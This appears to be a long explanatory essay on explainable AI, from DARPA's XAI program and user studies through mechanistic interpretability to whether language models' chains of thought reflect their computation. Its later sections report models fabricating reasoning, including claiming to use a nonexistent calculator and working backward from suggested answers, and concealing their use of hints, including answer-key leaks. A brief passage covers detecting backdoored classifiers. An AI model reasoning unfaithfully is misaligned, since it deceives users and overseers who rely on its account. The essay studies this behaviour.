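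In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off individual units to test whether networks use them. In a network that recognises scenes, they disabled the four units most important for recognising ski resorts, which included detectors of snow and mountains. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81% to 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

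DARPA's program funded only part of this work. The original method appeared in April 2017, a month before the program started, and its acknowledgements list other funders. The 2020 paper acknowledges the program, so DARPA helped pay for research on mechanisms inside networks, although it had set out to help users. The experiments on units did not test whether users benefited.

### Explanations and over-reliance

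Researchers outside the program who tested explanations on people during the same period got more discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test. They made the AI about as accurate as the people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

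In several experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a readable model. Some saw exactly how the model calculated its price from a few facts, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were better at predicting the model's output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. They had a better mental model in one sense and still made worse corrections, which does not fit the IHMC psychologists' chain.

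*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. DARPA's experiments could not have revealed such a loss, because people took part in all four conditions and none measured how the system would have performed alone.

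Explanations do not always encourage over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. This agrees with DARPA's finding that the task must be difficult enough for explanations to help. It may also explain why the StarCraft players benefited, since they had been told when the agent would fail. In the review experiment, the highlighted words showed people reasons for the AI's answer, which they could take as support even if the answer was wrong. This difference would explain why the StarCraft and review experiments had opposite results, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

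Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explanation and trust across 90 studies, but much of that trust could be misplaced. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that explanation tools can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the predicted outcome, in which case more trust would be harmful.

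Most explanation methods have never been tested with users. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the literature and found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI included tests of their explanations on people. DARPA was unusual in insisting on experiments, even though its teams' studies had flaws.

### Lessons from tutoring programs

Some of the sharpest criticism of the program came from researchers it funded. Clancey, who had built the tutoring program GUIDON, and the psychologist Robert Hoffman were both on the IHMC team. In *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they compared the program with earlier work on tutoring software and argued that this earlier work had already taught researchers a great deal about explanation and uncovered many of the same difficulties.

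Clancey (2019) had made a broader complaint in a talk to a human factors panel. He said that the builders of expert systems treated explanation as an obvious requirement from the start, and that the MYCIN group used the program's explanations every day to improve it. DARPA's teams were instead adding explanations to models without considering the work people would do with them. He insisted that explanation is "not just a module". A pilot with seconds to act needs a different explanation from a planner with weeks, and an explanation module would not have prevented the Boeing 737 Max crashes. He added that he meant to put DARPA's program in context, not to criticise it.

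The teams' results largely support the complaint about teaching. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an AI's explanations is a learning activity, and that researchers should design explanations as a form of education. The Charles River team's players needed a tutorial before they would believe what they read. DARPA's slides list the effort of interpreting explanations as an obstacle, and Gregor and Benbasat had reported in 1999 that people ignore explanations that take too much effort.

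But DARPA's teams faced a problem that the older work could not have solved. They had to discover what a network had learned before they could teach it, whereas GUIDON could teach from MYCIN's rules, which were in words that doctors used. In Amidar, the teams found that the network had learned almost nothing worth teaching. The program also tested its explanations more thoroughly than its predecessors had. Neither Clancey's texts about meningitis nor Swartout's XPLAIN had gone through a controlled trial.

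### Which goals the program met

Measured against the aims in DARPA's call, the results are mixed:

| Goal | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying explanations | Met | Users preferred systems that explained their decisions |
| Better mental models | Partly met | Gains in StarCraft; only combined explanations helped in the tank game; no clear gain in Amidar |
| Better task performance | Partly met | Higher scores in StarCraft, with planted faults |
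| Appropriate trust | Partly met | StarCraft players chose better when to use the agent; the radiology study had no comparison group |
| Correcting the system | Partly met | Users found flaws in a StarCraft agent; Berkeley's driving system changed its behaviour on users' advice |
| Explainable models as accurate as the best | Not shown in general | Guided Zoom improved accuracy on three sets of pictures |

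"Partly met" is a generous verdict on trust, because the evidence comes mainly from one game with faults that the experimenters had designed. The last goal is even harder to assess. Turek's slides repeat DARPA's graph of accuracy against explainability and add a better curve for the program's new techniques, but the graph is still labeled "notional" after four years of research.

The results are also hard to combine because the teams used different games, pictures and measures, and some left out basic details. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues, the program's psychologists, urged researchers to report their participants, instructions, procedures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. They also recommended evaluating the person and the machine together, and thought tasks such as finding bugs were promising. Oregon State's review experiment followed that advice most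 closely.

### Software, scales and later use

On the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a library of software as the final product. The software company Kitware assembled it as the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which collects code, data and papers from the teams and includes a package for producing saliency maps with methods such as RISE. The toolkit makes the techniques easier to reuse, but developers won't learn whether a technique will help users just by downloading it.

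*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues on the IHMC team, provides a checklist for judging whether an explanation is well made and questionnaires on users' satisfaction and trust. It keeps these separate from tests of mental models and performance. The distinction proved useful in the Amidar study, where people were fairly satisfied with the explanations (3.53 out of 5) but predicted the agents' behavior hardly any better. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists further guidance from the team on evaluating people and AI systems together, some of it published as late as 2023.

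*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed what had succeeded and failed. During the program, Carnegie Mellon's team worked with TrojAI, a program of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, and built a tool that helps people find classifiers secretly trained to fail when a certain pattern appears. According to Turek, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 did alone. There is less evidence that anyone used the results afterwards, though the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later paid for further work on XAITK's saliency package, for use in testing AI systems.

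None of DARPA's later programs appears to have documented any use of the user studies. In the second half of his slides, Turek sketches a different way to decide whether to trust a machine with difficult decisions, by comparing its choices with those of trusted people in situations that have no right answer. DARPA took up that idea in 2022 in a program called In the Moment.

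## Explanation as the mechanism inside the network

A mechanistic explanation describes what each part of a network does and how the parts together produce the behaviour. Researchers test it by intervention, which means deliberately changing a part. DARPA's program judged explanations by what they did for users, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly judge them by whether they are true of the network.

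Philosophers of science had worked out this kind of explanation for systems such as cells and brains. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies it to neural networks. Researchers break a network's behaviour into simpler operations, then find the part of the network that performs each one. They may also build a working model from these parts to see whether it behaves like the original. Naming the laboratory network's two hidden units "or" and "and" was a small example of this.

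Mechanistic interpretability has an aim close to that of MYCIN's trace, but MYCIN could print its steps because people had written them. In a network, researchers have to discover the readable steps, and the names they give to the parts could be wrong. Mechanistic explanations also have to stop somewhere, and Rabiza notes that they usually end at components that specialists in the subject find unproblematic, much as Clancey's justifications ended at a familiar pattern.

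### From pictures of neurons to circuits

Early researchers studied one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time. As Davies and Khakzar recount, they either searched a collection for the pictures that activated a neuron most or generated such a picture. To generate one, the software starts from random noise, calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes and repeats. Saliency maps use the same calculation, but for the network's output instead of a neuron inside it.

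In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues published a detailed study of these pictures under the name feature visualisation. Generated pictures have an advantage over the human-labelled photographs that Network Dissection relied on. Nearly every photograph of a wheel also contains a road, but a picture generated for a neuron that responds to wheels and ignores roads need not include one.

A picture of what activates a neuron doesn't show how the network computes that activation. In 2020 Olah and other researchers began *Circuits*, a series of articles in which they interpreted the weights between neurons. One neuron in an image network detected cars. Its weights raised its activation when neurons in the previous layer detected windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Once researchers know what each neuron detects, they can read these weights as a rule for recognizing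 cars.

Rabiza describes a more thorough case, in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied how the network detects curves. They aimed to write out the algorithm and then build it into a new network from scratch. This is a demanding test because any step missing from the explanation would also be missing from the new network.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), much of this early work appeared on blogs and forums and developed separately from other interpretability research. When the two groups met, researchers in language processing complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

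Language models needed a different analysis because they are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and layers of ordinary neurons process each list separately.

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They analyzed separately how the weights of an attention head (one unit of an attention layer) determine which earlier position the head copies from and how they determine what it copies. This let them explain some heads in very small transformers completely. For instance, suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer marks the position of "Dalloway" with the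 information that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", a head in the next layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the score of "Dalloway" as the next word.

### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete published case also concerns a tiny transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one attention layer and 512 neurons to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 add up to 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

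The network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 hours is one full turn and 2 hours more. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine.

2. Combine the angles using the formula

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

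   and the matching formula for the sine.

3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 if it isn't.

4. Do this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the results and choose the answer with the highest total.

The last step is needed because a single value of k barely separates the right answer from the others. The right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores 0.998. If all five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of all five waves.

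Nanda and colleagues noticed that the weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, so they used a Fourier transform to separate the waves by frequency. The network's representation of the input numbers used only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers made significant use of 5 of those. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers could be approximated with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

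They then replaced or removed parts of the network. The table shows the resulting loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

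The last result is the most persuasive. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. The improvements in the third and fourth rows are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost certain of every answer, but they suggest that what the explanation leaves out contributes little to the network's performance. The explanation is approximate for individual neurons, and 79 of them did not fit a single frequency well.

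Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track learning that the network's answers did not show. Networks trained on this task memorise their training examples quickly, and much later their accuracy on new examples jumps, which researchers call grokking. By measuring how well the network did using only the five frequencies, they found that it was building the circuit between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while its loss on new examples stayed flat. Accuracy on new examples jumped afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised.

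Unusually, the mechanism in this case comes with a justification, because anyone who knows the trigonometry can see why the steps give the right answer. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

Explaining a network also depended on finding the right mathematical description. Researchers who applied the same Fourier transform to networks trained on multiplication found that the networks seemed to need every frequency, and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the difficulty came from the choice of transform. The network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do, and only a few frequencies matter under a transform suited to multiplication.

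An explanation of one network may not fit another trained on the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network's random initial weights determine which frequencies it adopts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

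### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even in a single network, more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. Suppose the laboratory network, which orders a repeat test when exactly one of two laboratories finds bacteria, had a second copy of its "and" unit. The output unit subtracts both copies and orders a repeat test when

or − and₁ − and₂ > 0.5.

When both laboratories find bacteria, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the network doesn't order a repeat test. Removing one of the two copies of the "and" unit raises the total to 0, which leads to the same decision. The "or" unit therefore gives the right answer in all four cases when paired with either copy, so a search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour would find two. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither "and" unit mattered, although removing both makes the network order a repeat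 test when it shouldn't.

Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, because more than one explanation fits the evidence. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues studied it in networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

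Nanda and colleagues' tests largely rule out backup mechanisms. The ten directions were enough for the network to do the task, and nothing else in it could take over when the researchers removed them. Ruling out alternatives is much harder in a large network. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues often found several mechanisms contributing to one result in parallel. They argue that researchers should still identify a mechanism even if the model could do without it.

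### Three features in two dimensions

Most neurons in a language model have no single meaning, which further complicates explanation. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The suspected reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has neurons, and so has to spread each one over many neurons.

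Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose they have to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature gets its own pair of activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

These pairs are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows. If several features are active, the network adds their pairs together. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in the feature's pair and adding the results.

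| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | After replacing negative readings with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the other two features get false readings of −0.5, but the threshold removes them and the result is exactly right. When A and B are both active, the threshold still removes the third feature, but A and B each read half their true value. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as when none are active.

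The arrangement therefore works well only if features are seldom active together. This is plausible for language, where most sentences have nothing to do with French, baseball or DNA. But the arrangement makes individual neurons very hard to label. The first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so no single label fits it.

This is worse than the case of P and Q, where two units represented only two properties, because two activations generally cannot determine three unknown numbers. Recovering the features requires assuming that only a few are active at once.

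### Unmixing the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixture, using that assumption. It takes in a list of activations, x, from one place in the model. From these it computes a much longer list, f, with one number for each candidate feature, and replaces negative values with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up a fixed pattern for each feature that is active. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training minimises

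‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes every active feature, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fixed patterns have length 1, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the patterns to compensate.

The penalty distorts the result slightly even in the simplest case, when only A is active. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − f)² + λf. With λ = 0.2, the best value of f is 0.9, which is 10% below A's true strength of 1.

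A more serious problem arises when A and B often occur together. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. But in the three-feature example A and B add up to (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1, so a single candidate feature for the pair incurs a penalty of only λ. Because the penalty partly shapes the autoencoder's features, training may produce a feature meaning "A and B" even though the model represents the two separately.

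Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic published an autoencoder with 34 million features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. Many features were easy to name, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The features also depend on the training run. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Both runs could find features that the model uses, but neither list could be called complete.

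### How an attribution graph is made

A list of features does not show how one leads to another. For that, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but does a different job. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. With these features, the researchers draw a graph of how the model reached one particular output:

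1. They train the transcoder to minimise its reconstruction error plus a charge for active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

2. They put the features in place of the model's neurons, which gives a replacement model. It does not always behave like the original. In a test on a smaller model with 18 layers, the two agreed on the next token in half of the cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence.

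3. They adjust the replacement for one prompt. They add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, in the form of "error nodes", and copy the original model's attention patterns. The output then matches exactly.

4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

   contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two.

   A feature's contributions from all sources add up to its total input, just as in a single hidden unit.

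5. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

6. They label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones together.

7. They change those features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

The error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The nodes do show how much is missing, but no one can interpret what they contain. For Haiku, the *Circuit Tracing* transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active on each token.

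The replacement may also reach the same output in a different way, much as TREPAN's tree could agree with a network without describing its steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a shortened form of the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?" A version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven consecutive features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged into one step. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph hides this if the model does it too.

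To test the graphs, researchers compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same change in the original model and the replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs can therefore suggest what to test, and their short connections are more trustworthy than long chains.

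The graphs also leave out part of the mechanism. Because the attention patterns are copied, a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model first identified Texas and then its capital, as a person probably would, or had learned from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

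In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that did not go through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before carrying out any interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. They then tested the graph on the model itself:

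| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, those for naming a capital hardly change, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This swap is the best evidence that the model used Texas as a step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the California features produced Sacramento. But suppressing a feature meant forcing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger change than switching it off. The tests are therefore better evidence that these features can control the answer than of how much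 they normally contribute compared with the memorised link.

In another case, the model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man and a carrot and ending with "grab it", and wrote the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written anything. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word of the second line. Making the same change at any other position had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed those features.

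The researchers acknowledge that these cases are selective, estimating that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The researchers also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, although the interventions provide some check on that judgement.

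Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, have replicated and extended the method.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Dallas case showed that a model can use an unspoken intermediate step, but not how often this happens. In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger test, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It used a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later. The method needs neither an autoencoder nor hand-written labels.

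If h is the list of numbers at some layer, the lens first calculates

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

which is how much a small change at that layer alters the model's final layer, now and at later positions in the text. On one prompt, this would mix up what a state generally means with how the model happens to be using it. Averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves mainly the general meaning. The model's own output weights then turn J × h into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

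The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal state and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken step. The swap produced the answer matching the new step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much better evidence than one striking case because the results include the failures. Still, the swap did not work as predicted in a large minority of trials.

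The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which fits a model that identifies the animal first and then its number of legs.

The words on the list accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. To find out whether the rest mattered, the researchers measured the model's whole representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder.

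| Part of the concept swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match (of 90 questions) |
|---|---|
| The part the lens can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while preventing the concept from returning to the first part | 6% |

The part of the activations that the lens could express accounted for only about 10 to 15% of their variation but most of their effect on the answer. A method designed to reconstruct as much of the activations as possible could easily have used most of its capacity on the rest.

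The title compares this small part to a "global workspace", a neuroscience theory of how information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. To test the comparison, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. Across 192 trials, which also used animals, months and number words, the swap worked in 76, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and badly for number words.

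The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method with a small example reproduced on an open model, says the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

In its basic form, the lens can only express concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. A readable list can also mislead, because the model may not be using a listed concept for the task at hand. In one experiment, the model read passages in Spanish and other languages, and the researchers swapped the name of the language, for instance "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model then answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the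 passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, although the lens had listed "Spanish" about as often in this task as in the others.

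## Whether a language model's own account of its reasoning explains it

A user can ask a language model "why?" and get an answer in fluent English, much as a doctor could with MYCIN. But MYCIN's software looked up the rules it had just applied and translated them into English. A language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another, and no part of the system looks up what the network computed and puts it into words.

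The way the model reached an answer could still influence its explanation, though this isn't guaranteed. Attention layers can copy information from earlier positions in the conversation, including those where the model produced the answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple example from the company's work on attribution graphs. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

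The graph for the same sum showed two parallel paths and no step that carried a 1. One path estimated the size of the answer and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they point to 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

An intervention supports part of this account. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation, and replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. But attribution graphs are incomplete, so the model might also do some carrying that this graph leaves out.

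Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without them and developed its own method.

The model's explanation is a good justification, because it proves that 36 + 59 is 95 and anyone can check it, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations had the same limitation, but an engineer could still consult the expert system's own trace. A language model has no readable trace to consult. It also writes its justification in the first person, as in "I added the ones", so a user can easily mistake it for a record of what the model did.

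### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained its addition after it had answered, so the explanation could not affect the result. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, and it can help produce that answer. For example, a model multiplying 36 by 59 might first write that 36 × 60 is 2,160 and that it must then subtract 36. Everything it has written becomes input for the next token, so it can use the 2,160 without computing it again. If it wrote the wrong product, its answer could also be wrong.

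A model can use its chain of thought to reach an answer, but it may also have settled on the answer before writing anything, in which case the written steps play no part in producing it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested for this difference by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes into them. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

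Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its reasoning only sometimes matched its computation. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, a graph of the model's computation showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph for that problem showed no sign of a calculation.

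The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem with a suggested final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. A reader would see a calculation that happened to confirm the suggestion. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps changed to fit them, but in the square-root problem the model gave the correct value whatever they suggested.

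### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

Looking inside the network for every answer would be far too slow, so most tests of whether a model's account explains its reasoning examine its behaviour. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They compared similar questions that differed in a biasing detail, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The detail changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

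Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. This training usually rewards only the final answer, so there was some hope that the reasoning text would be more revealing. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025 by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

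Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and a second language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of added text:

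| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

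Overall the figure was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do reliably better than smaller ones.

These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1, which both tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Judging Young's data with a different automatic method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some switches may also have been luck, because a model that is unsure between four options will sometimes move to the suggested one without using the hint. A single percentage for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

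Models mentioned the improper hints most often, which should reassure someone looking for misconduct, and mentioned hints presented as their own earlier answers least often. But when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward, the models came to use the hints more, yet mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young also used a cruder test, searching for keywords in the chain of thought and the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn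 about the hint.

The problem also occurs on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for signs of unfaithfulness on such questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions with different reasoning each time. A model that says yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" cannot have got both answers by comparing the rivers' lengths. Reasoning models did better than other models on this test but still showed some unfaithfulness.

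A user can run a similar check on a single answer. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in a chain of thought, then running the model again on the altered question, much like deleting the penicillin allergy from the patient's record. This tests whether the factor matters but doesn't show whether the steps in between are true.

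### Tasks that need written steps

A model can use a hint such as "the professor believes the answer is A" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hint tests are therefore a poor guide to the cases that matter most for safety. Planning something harmful would probably take enough steps for a model to benefit from writing them down.

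To test this, METR took mathematics problems with whole-number answers that each model had failed in all ten attempts, and added a clue to the answer. A model that now got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decode. METR also asked the models to decode each clue immediately, and so found out which clues they could not use without a chain of thought.

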